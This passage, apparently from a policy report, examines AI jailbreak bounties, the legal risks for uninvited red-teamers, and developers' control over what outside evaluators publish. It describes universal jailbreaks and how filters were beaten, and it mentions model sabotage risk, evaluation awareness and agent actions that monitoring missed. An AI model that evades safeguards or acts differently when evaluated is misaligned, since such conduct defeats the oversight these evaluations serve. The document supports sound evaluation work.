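Anthropic continued to run bounties while it rebuilt the filters. Its own staff reported the results in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Hunters now had eight questions, and the top reward rose from $25,000 to $35,000 over the series. The paper calls an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets passing answers to more than five of the eight questions.

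| Design of the filters | Hunters' requests | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, attacks that passed on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for input and output | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| A cheap filter, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

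The hunters who passed all eight questions against the oldest design reported taking 27 hours on average, about as long as the average hunter had spent in the first bounty before stopping. The one hunter who did so against the second design took 100 hours.

The bounty on the third design was clean by the strict criterion. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that system, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. This is the most direct evidence available that a bounty can be clean even when the kind of jailbreak it was meant to find exists, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it.

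The paper calls the final version the most robust of the four, with about 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand requests compared with 0.019 for the oldest design. At the older rate, 198,000 requests would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. So the final version is probably better than the oldest, but this calculation doesn't show that it is better than the third design, whose rate would produce one or none 48% of the time. Anthropic also changed the terms between the second and third bounties by replacing four of the questions, giving hunters sample questions with marking schemes, and paying more for universal attacks and less for narrow ones.

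The definition of "universal" also changed. Cunningham and colleagues describe a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on "a majority" of the target questions. The single attack on the final version passed on at least six of eight, a majority, but the paper reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak because no attack passed on all eight.

Bounties also miss jailbreaks found by people who never apply. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people see on social media and public forums, if the jailbreaks concern biological threats.

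### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run a series of private bounties for universal jailbreaks on biological risks. Later bounties followed the format of *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which OpenAI launched in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks online. Participants had to apply or be invited, and then sign a non-disclosure agreement. They were looking for a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent answer all ten of the bounty's questions from a new chat.

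Later rounds changed some of the terms. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) also required that the prompt not trigger its moderation system. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward.

| Model | Questions | Reward for one universal prompt | Reward for several prompts that together answer everything |
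|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 10 | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 5 | $25,000 | None listed |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Not stated | $50,000 | None listed |

Fewer questions should make the prize easier to win. If a prompt has an 80% chance of getting each answer, and the questions are independent, it will get every answer 11% of the time with ten questions and 33% of the time with five. In practice, whether anyone wins can depend on one hard question. In Anthropic's invited bounty, more than 30 reports passed on the easiest question and only four on the hardest, so whoever picks the questions has a lot of influence over the result.

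The second reward, for several prompts used together, was a good idea because a real attacker has no reason to use only one. Without it, hunters who partly succeed have to rely on the smaller awards that OpenAI gives at its discretion.

The GPT-5.5 round was also narrow in scope. It covered only the model in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's programming app, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. A result there might not apply to ChatGPT on a phone, which could have different filters.

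In its July 2026 announcement, a year after the first bounty, OpenAI did not report how many people had taken part in the earlier rounds or whether anyone had won. The participants could not tell the public either, because their non-disclosure agreements covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. The doubled reward does not show whether anyone had won, since OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had, or because somebody had and it wanted more reports.

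OpenAI has disclosed more about tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. It said the institute had filed more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports while testing safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and that some of them had led to fixes. The bounties covered both of these products, among others, but the public doesn't know whether bounty hunters also found weaknesses in their safeguards.

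### Several verdicts on one model

Anthropic's clean bounty for Fable 5 did not settle whether the model was safe to release. Within days, the US government imposed export controls because of a jailbreak that Amazon had reported, and Anthropic withdrew the model. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic called the technique "narrow, non-universal" and said it had uncovered only minor software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, who had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report.

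The AI security firm 0DIN used another standard. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, says 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The firm has a commercial interest in finding flaws, but its figures partly favor Anthropic, since 11 is fewer than the 91 working jailbreaks it had counted for Opus 4.8 and the 130 for Opus 4.7.

These findings are consistent with Anthropic's claim, because a model can resist every universal jailbreak that hunters try and still have eleven narrower ones. The government was worried about a narrow one. In another dispute that June, Anthropic judged a claim about its own product. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that the company examined a researcher's examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the rest contained only general, public information.

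After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks and published a draft scale for rating them from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much more the jailbreak lets attackers do than their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily attackers could obtain it. The scale partly answers Willison's complaint about the first bounty, because a partial jailbreak can now receive a score.

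Some of the scoring choices favour the developer. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools rates 0 overall, so the same behaviour can get a lower severity rating because other companies' models have caught up. That is a reasonable way to measure added danger, but it could mislead someone who wants to know how well the filters work. A technique also scores 0 for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Secrecy makes an attack less likely in the short term, but someone else may find the technique independently. The draft does let reviewers raise a score above the calculated level, but not lower it.

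### The case for narrow criteria and secrecy

Sharma and colleagues defend the universal criterion by arguing that an amateur making a weapon would need reliable, detailed answers from the model at nearly every step. The process has many steps, and an amateur can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. If someone has a 60% chance of a good answer at each of ten steps and needs all ten, the chance of success is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. The 60% comes from the researchers' most successful hunter. They admit that real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, and an attacker could fill some gaps from textbooks or other models.

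This argument is much weaker for cyberattacks, where one very good answer may be enough. Anthropic's draft scale allows for this by letting a reviewer raise the rating when a narrow technique reveals a critical flaw in widely used software.

Narrow criteria also keep a developer's staff from spending their time on trivial reports. OpenAI, for example, excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or facts that anyone could find with a search engine.

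The case for secrecy is strongest for the prompts and the answers. Publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons would give it to the people the filters are meant to stop, and a developer can't always fix a jailbreak quickly. But it wouldn't help an attacker much if a company published the number of hunters, the hours they spent and the best score anyone reached. Anthropic published these figures for its demonstration, along with the winners' names.

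An earlier public event, at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, used delay and anonymity instead. Eight companies let about 2,200 people attack their language models in 50-minute sessions. Participants did not know whose model they were attacking, and the organisers held back their findings until the following year, which gave the companies time to respond. The sessions totalled roughly 1,800 hours, more than Anthropic reported for Fable 5, but 50 minutes is too short for the kind of attack that took Anthropic's hunters 27 hours.

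Outside organisers still run such contests. The security company Gray Swan is offering $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from several leading developers (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Unlike separate company bounties, a contest like this can hold every model to the same criterion. At DEF CON, anonymity probably made it easier for eight rivals to take part, but it also prevented customers from using the results to choose between them.

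## Permission: the legal position of people who test without an invitation

Anthropic's bounty hunters had permission to attack its filters, but many people who find flaws in AI systems do not. They are academics, journalists or hobbyists who open an ordinary account, choose their own question and publish what they find. The developer has no say over their methods or what they count as a flaw, but it controls their accounts, and its terms of service usually forbid this kind of testing.

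### Bans and lawsuits

The quickest response for a developer is to close the researcher's account, which needs no court and also stops any other work the researcher was doing with the model. The developer can also sue for breach of the terms of service, which are a contract. In the United States, it might add a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that covers people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation. It could also bring a claim under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, including software.

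*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. The terms for most of these companies' systems prohibited jailbreaking and similar tests. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have a process for appealing against a ban.

The team knew of researchers whom OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended, but it withheld most of the details to protect their anonymity. The one public case was that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had helped show that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the suspensions cost him hundreds of dollars. Its bans also covered credit cards and email addresses.

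This evidence is mostly anecdotal. Longpre and colleagues drew on their own experience and their colleagues', and acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone who was too worried to start. They also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax. The punishments they report are bans, not lawsuits. Their nearest example of a legal threat is OpenAI's allegation, in response to a copyright suit by the *New York Times*, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

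More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). The Hacking Policy Council (2024), which campaigns for legal protection for this kind of research, told the US Copyright Office that the number of signatures was a sign of a "high likelihood of chilling effect". The signatures show that many people were worried, but not how much research they gave up.

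Researchers' worry about being sued or banned can affect what the public learns about a model, even if no one sues. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers may choose milder attacks to avoid these risks, and that they concentrate on a few systems they can run on their own computers, such as Meta's Llama 2. If outsiders have published few flaws in a product, the reason may be strong safeguards or a developer that is quick to ban people.

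### What a safe harbour covers

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two voluntary promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, the developer would not sue people who test in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend those people's accounts, and would reinstate any it had wrongly suspended.

Suppose a researcher is checking whether a chatbot gives teenagers dangerous diet advice. A legal safe harbour would protect her from a lawsuit by the company, but the company could still close her account halfway through the study. A technical safe harbour would prevent that. Neither would give her access to the model without its safeguards, or to data on how often teenagers ask about diets. She would need a right of access for those, which obliges a company to provide what it would otherwise withhold.

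Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers something close to a right of access to social media, letting them request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, think this could extend to AI products that such platforms offer. Two campaign groups had already asked Microsoft for data on its Copilot assistant. But a right to data about a product does not include a right to attack it, and it is still unclear how far the law reaches. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to red-team them, but Harrington and Vermeulen found that the Act did not specify minimum conditions for outside scrutiny.

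A company's safe harbour also can't stop prosecutors from bringing charges, and in some places it is a crime to generate certain images even as a test. That includes tests for some of the worst flaws. In the winter of 2025–26, people used xAI's Grok to make sexual images of women and children. An outsider who checked whether Grok could still make such images of children would have risked committing a crime. Only a government can remove that risk, for example by authorising particular testers.

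### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues. The researchers thought the wording left some doubt about what it protected, and in February 2025 several of them wrote in the Stanford brief that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection.

The terms have stayed strict. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. They concluded that the terms would prohibit research into how easily guardrails fail, whether or not it was called red-teaming. OpenAI also required its approval for any national security use, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it. They did not interview researchers or measure enforcement, so their comparison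 shows what the companies could do to a tester rather than what the companies usually do.

New rules can add to the uncertainty. In October 2026 Anthropic banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models (Shanklin, 2026). Someone who insults a chatbot for an hour to test its safeguards could argue that the abuse was not needless, but may not know in advance whether Anthropic would agree.

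Researchers had also asked the US government for a copyright exemption covering "trustworthiness" research, such as tests for bias or harmful answers. The Copyright Office refused in October 2024. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, reasoned that the problems they described "arise from third-party control of online platforms" and not from section 1201. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the office on these decisions, had supported an exemption.

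The refusal helped researchers more than it seemed to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the office did not consider three common techniques violations of section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. Breaking encryption for the same research could still be illegal. Researchers can ask for an exemption again, because the office reconsiders exemptions every three years. Those it granted in 2024 took effect on 28 October.

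The anti-hacking law is less settled. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But a test for racial bias is not obviously security research, and the bounty platform HackerOne has pressed the department to clarify how the policy applies to AI. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

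HackerOne launched an AI safe harbour in January 2026. A company that adopts it promises not to sue good-faith AI researchers, to waive some of its terms of service for them, and to support them if someone else sues, as SiliconANGLE reported in *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). The safe harbour covers only systems the company owns or controls, so a shop whose chatbot is built on another company's model could authorise attacks on its own software but not on the model.

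Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, new programmes get the platform's older safe harbour for ordinary security research by default, but a company has to opt in to the AI version. Opting in does not widen the scope of its bounty. Longpre and colleagues had criticised policies at Meta and Anthropic under which the company alone decided whether a researcher had acted in good faith. HackerOne's guidance is better because the two sides are meant to agree, and to look to best practice if they can't, but nobody has the power to settle a dispute. The published promises also don't include keeping accounts open, although waiving the terms removes the usual reason for a ban.

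Small differences in wording can change which research counts as good faith. HackerOne's definition of good-faith security research requires people to avoid harm "to individuals or the public". IBM (2025) uses nearly the same definition but adds "and IBM". A researcher who embarrasses the company with an accurate finding has arguably harmed it, and so may not meet IBM's definition.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised the state to consider safe harbours for third-party evaluators. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, one of the report's senior advisors, had both co-written the original safe harbour proposal, so the endorsement is not quite independent.

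A company might also lose if it did sue. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Lemley and Henderson, 2024) questions whether many restrictions in AI terms are enforceable. If they are not, a tester has less to fear from a contract claim than the wording suggests. But few academics can afford to find out in court, and a company can block a login without an enforceable contract. Bans are therefore the bigger practical obstacle, and the new legal promises offer the least protection against them.

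### Clauses against publishing results

In some industries, contracts let customers test a product freely but not publish the results. Such a term is usually called a *DeWitt clause*, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 1983 he and two colleagues published speed tests of several database programs, and Oracle's did badly. By the usual account, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, tried to get him fired. Oracle then began forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its permission, and other database companies did the same.

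A DeWitt clause lets a developer block the publication of test results. If the developer approves only the flattering ones, the published evidence is distorted even when every number is accurate.

At least one AI company, the video-generation software maker Luma AI, has a similar term, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Publishing Benchmarks*, an entry in a database that tracks online contracts. The entry labels the clause type "common", on 281 of 352 platforms, but those platforms probably don't all ban publishing benchmarks. The entry counts 4,244 other provisions of this type, or about 15 per platform, so the type must cover much more than that.

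The leading language-model developers don't seem to ban people from publishing test results. Davidson and colleagues sorted the five companies' restrictions into 15 categories, and none concerned publishing test results. Testing firms such as Vals AI also regularly publish unflattering scores. More commonly, developers restrict using a model's output to build a competitor, as xAI's terms do. That could make a rival's lawyers wary of running a comparison, but it doesn't stop a university from publishing one.

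Anthropic's disclosure policy for security flaws restricts when researchers can publish. CyberScoop reports that they must not reveal even that a flaw exists without notice from the company, though Anthropic says it supports their right to publish eventually. The policy also limits them to the minimum testing needed to prove the flaw exists. One demonstration is enough to prove a leak of customer data, but finding out how often a jailbreak works takes many attempts. A rule written for ordinary software could therefore get in the way of measuring how serious an AI flaw is. Confidentiality agreements for invited evaluators can be much more restrictive.

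### Models that anyone can download

Testers need none of these permissions for an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes the *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, inspect its internals and retrain it, without an account that the developer could close. Some licences still restrict what people may do with a model, as *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) points out, but the developer can't easily monitor their use.

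In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI ran the models' weights on local machines instead of using DeepSeek's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that, with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. A developer that could veto publication might well have blocked these findings.

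Yet the evaluator had its own interests. President Trump's AI plan had directed CAISI to assess Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results with the words "American AI dominates". The test conditions may also have been unequal. Two of the American models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, were available only through hosted services, where extra filters could have helped them. DeepSeek's own app might also have filters that a local copy lacks. But anyone who doubts the 94% figure can download the same DeepSeek model and repeat the test.

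An uninvited tester can also choose questions that the developer has never seen. When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, the model scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, a gap of 34 percentage points instead of 7. DeepSeek's model may have seen some of the public problems in training, or PortBench may test skills at which it is weaker.

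Open weights are much less useful for checking claims about the most advanced systems, because most of those are closed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Overall, it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Testing GLM-5.2 also can't show whether OpenAI's filters work or whether OpenAI's staff notice when an agent misbehaves.

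NIST (2026) cautions that people who run an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist jailbreak prompts well. A good score on a jailbreak test therefore shows that the model will refuse an amateur who only types requests, but not that it will refuse a skilled attacker who can retrain it.

Running a large model takes money too. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they fill 640 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026), Z.ai also held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. During that time, even an open-weight developer was deciding who could examine the model.

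### When the tester might be an impostor

Developers have good reason not to simply exempt researchers from their rules, because anyone can claim to be one. A request for nerve-agent instructions looks the same whether it comes from a safety tester or a poisoner. Real credentials don't prove that a request is harmless either. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked researchers who were using Claude for possible bioweapon research, Tom's Guide reported.

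Longpre and colleagues answer that protection should depend on how testers behave rather than who they are. Testers would have to obey the law, stay within scope, stop if they came across private data, report flaws promptly, and keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who broke these rules would lose the protection, so a criminal would gain nothing by claiming it.

This works well for lawsuits, because a court can look at the whole record afterwards, but less well for bans, because a company has to decide whether to block an account while the requests are still arriving. If it waits and the user turns out to be a poisoner, they will still have the recipe even if they later lose the protection. Ninety days is also a long time in AI. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only 59 days after GLM-5.2, so a warning about one model might reach the public after that model has been replaced.

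Longpre and colleagues suggest addressing bans by having universities or other trusted bodies vet testers in advance. Each body would get its own access keys and answer for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. OpenAI and Anthropic already vet for some uses of AI by making organisations register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. A company might, however, approve only a few friendly institutions. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers who run their own access programmes can favour less commercially threatening research, and they want an independent body to manage access.

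The alternative is to let people test first and give them a proper appeal if the company bans them. Longpre and colleagues want companies to publish their criteria, answer appeals by a deadline and give reasons, ideally with independent reviewers. Harrington and Vermeulen propose a fast track for researchers. Appeals take up the company's staff time, and a banned tester still loses days or weeks. But people can use them without the backing of an institution.

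Whether testers should be vetted depends on what they are looking for. Vetting makes sense for people trying to extract weapons instructions, because one impostor could do enormous harm. It would be excessive for someone like Southen, who had no university to vouch for him and wanted to know whether an image generator copied other people's pictures.

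## Evidence and publication: who holds the logs and approves the report

People who test a model without an invitation may lose their accounts, but no developer edits their findings. Invited evaluators get far more access, and in exchange they usually sign a contract that limits what they may publish. Such a contract can give the developer four separate powers, which companies and journalists tend to group together as "editorial control".

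Suppose an evaluator inserts 100 forbidden actions into the work of a company's AI agents, and the company's monitoring misses 30. If the company *holds the records*, the transcripts stay on its computers, and the evaluator can't recheck them if someone later questions the count. If it may *comment on a draft*, it can ask the evaluator to open with the 70 actions it caught, but the evaluator can refuse. If it may *remove confidential material*, it can delete the explanation of how the other 30 went undetected and, under a loose definition of "confidential", perhaps the number 30 as well. If it has to *approve the text*, it can block the whole report.

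Letting the developer comment on a draft report does the least harm, because the developer can correct mistakes that evaluators make about a system they have known for only a few weeks. Letting the developer remove material is harder to judge, because the remaining sentences may all be true while the report as a whole misleads. Control of the records matters most when someone later doubts a result, as IBM found with Deep Blue's logs.

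Giving developers the power to approve reports can distort the public record in the same way as a DeWitt clause. If evaluators write 20 reports, five of them (25%) unfavourable, and developers block three of those five, only two of the 17 published reports (12%) are unfavourable.

### OpenAI's published terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is unusually open about these powers, and its appendix reproduces parts of the company's contracts with outside testers. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications. The company says it does this to protect confidential information and ensure factual accuracy.

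The contract wording is broader than that description. Testers may publish non-commercial research if they reveal none of OpenAI's confidential information and first submit the text for "review and approval in writing". The excerpt doesn't limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval, so under that wording it could block an accurate report that revealed nothing confidential. OpenAI may never have blocked a report, but if it had, the tester might not be free to disclose it.

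The definition of confidential information covers OpenAI's unreleased models, their outputs, and anything a tester creates or discovers by using them. A model stops counting as unreleased once the general public can use it, so a tester who waits for the launch has a better chance of publishing. But the definition also covers unreleased "versions and snapshots" of a model. OpenAI sometimes gives testers access to a *helpful-only* version that it does not sell, which answers any request, however harmful. Under this definition, results from that version stay confidential even after the ordinary version is released.

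Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, is less restrictive. It exempts non-commercial research on the publicly available version from confidentiality, and lifts confidentiality from most other information after two years, except trade secrets. In another excerpt, the terms of the agreement are themselves confidential, so a tester who signed it would need OpenAI's permission to disclose that OpenAI had the right to approve the text.

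Several testers have published under OpenAI's terms, including METR, which reported on GPT-5 in 2025. When a reader on LessWrong asked about redactions, Lucas Sato of METR replied that it had cut details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. This list shows readers roughly what is missing without revealing anything secret. Sato wrote that the cuts had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that review by the company was reasonable for a report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

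### A benchmark with a secret sponsor

A confidentiality clause can also hide a developer's involvement. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard new mathematics problems. It kept most of them secret so that models could not learn the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

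In January 2025 a LessWrong post drew wider attention to the arrangement. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding back a separate set as a check.

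Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke that promise. The released o3 scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it was not the model OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. The clause had already done harm by then. Mathematicians could not take OpenAI's role into account when deciding whether to contribute, and many people who read about the 25% score thought FrontierMath was an independent, secret test, not knowing that OpenAI had paid for it and held most of the answers.

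### What the companies promised and what they sought

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" within days. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control in private talks over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the talks.

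The companies mainly feared that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. One of Reuters' sources described two precautions under discussion: having company employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Neither precaution requires control over the text of a report. But another person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. That overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

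*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the timing and the companies' replies. One source said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge in September | Key findings published "without editorial control" | "Editorial independence" |
| Private position until at least 5 October, according to Reuters' sources | Strict control over what evaluators publish | Strict control over what evaluators publish |
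| Reply to Reuters | Evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reviews and signs off reports by new ones | It does not want to approve whole reports; it usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when the cuts are large |

Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story, though the anonymous sources may have their own reasons to talk and a final contract may differ from an opening position in the negotiation. Anthropic said it signs off on reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. That is a good reason for Anthropic to comment on drafts, but it could correct a new firm's misunderstandings without having the power to block the report. If Anthropic counts Faculty, the Accenture business it named in September as its first embedded evaluator, as a new firm, it could stop Faculty's report.

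OpenAI's reply is hard to reconcile with the contract wording it published in November 2025, which required written approval of the text. OpenAI may have changed its terms in the eleven months between the two, or it may have been describing its usual practice rather than what its contracts allow.

Second-hand accounts of these contracts conflict. According to Stan, one contract that Reuters saw states that companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without consent. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes contracts that forbid this. Radar Digital's account fits much better with everything else the companies have said, but outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the contracts.

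Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) came out two days after the Reuters story. The company announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it would keep some information private because it could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Evaluators would see this material and share evidence and "reasoned conclusions" with the public.

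Press reports described the deal differently. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both can be right, since a company can give up the power to approve a report but keep the power to redact it. How much readers learn from the report then depends on how the company uses that power.

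### The report on OpenAI's agents

METR and Redwood Research published their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026, before either company made its pledge. OpenAI limited what they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from the report. Radar Digital reports that the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. The investigators stated that they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions apart from the exclusions they had identified.

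Disclosing the edits deserves credit, but changes of emphasis are harder to assess than blacked-out lines because readers can't see which finding originally came first. The investigators apparently agreed to the changes rather than having them imposed, so how much the edits matter depends on how well the investigators stood up to their hosts.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the investigation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. This would make such trust less necessary. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could make the difficult judgements themselves. They could also tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one, which is nearly impossible if they see only the verdict.

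Cotra thinks the Hugging Face report got "pretty far" towards this standard, and that a careful reader can interpret it about as well as she can. The report has an appendix on its methods but leaves out the investigators' prompts and code. This omission matters more than it would in most studies because AI agents did most of the reading, and what they looked for depended on their instructions.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

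Anthropic also writes its own reports on the risks from its models and asks METR to review them. METR sees material that the public does not and judges how strong Anthropic's arguments are.

For its first review of 2026, METR read an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or Anthropic. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it found several of the supporting claims weak. It worried that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment tests. METR also said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

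The next review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this. Part of the argument rested on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

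A developer would have had strong reason to stop that review, so the review's publication in May is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not have full control of the text or did not use it. But one published criticism doesn't show how many others, if any, went unpublished.

METR also found a way to keep its criticism on record after a developer corrected the report. In both cases, Anthropic planned to revise its report in response. METR published a review of the original and another of the revised version, with an appendix on the differences, and told readers to rely on the first review. Otherwise, readers might have seen only the corrected report and a mild review, and never learned what METR had objected to.

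The dispute over Anthropic's next report, from August, was about one phrase in the public version, which said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

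The public sentence was a fair summary of Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close and how uncertain that guess was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It is hard to see how a rival could have used the words "it seems plausible", which have since been made public.

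### The assessment with most of the evidence missing

METR published that review on 5 November 2026 together with a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

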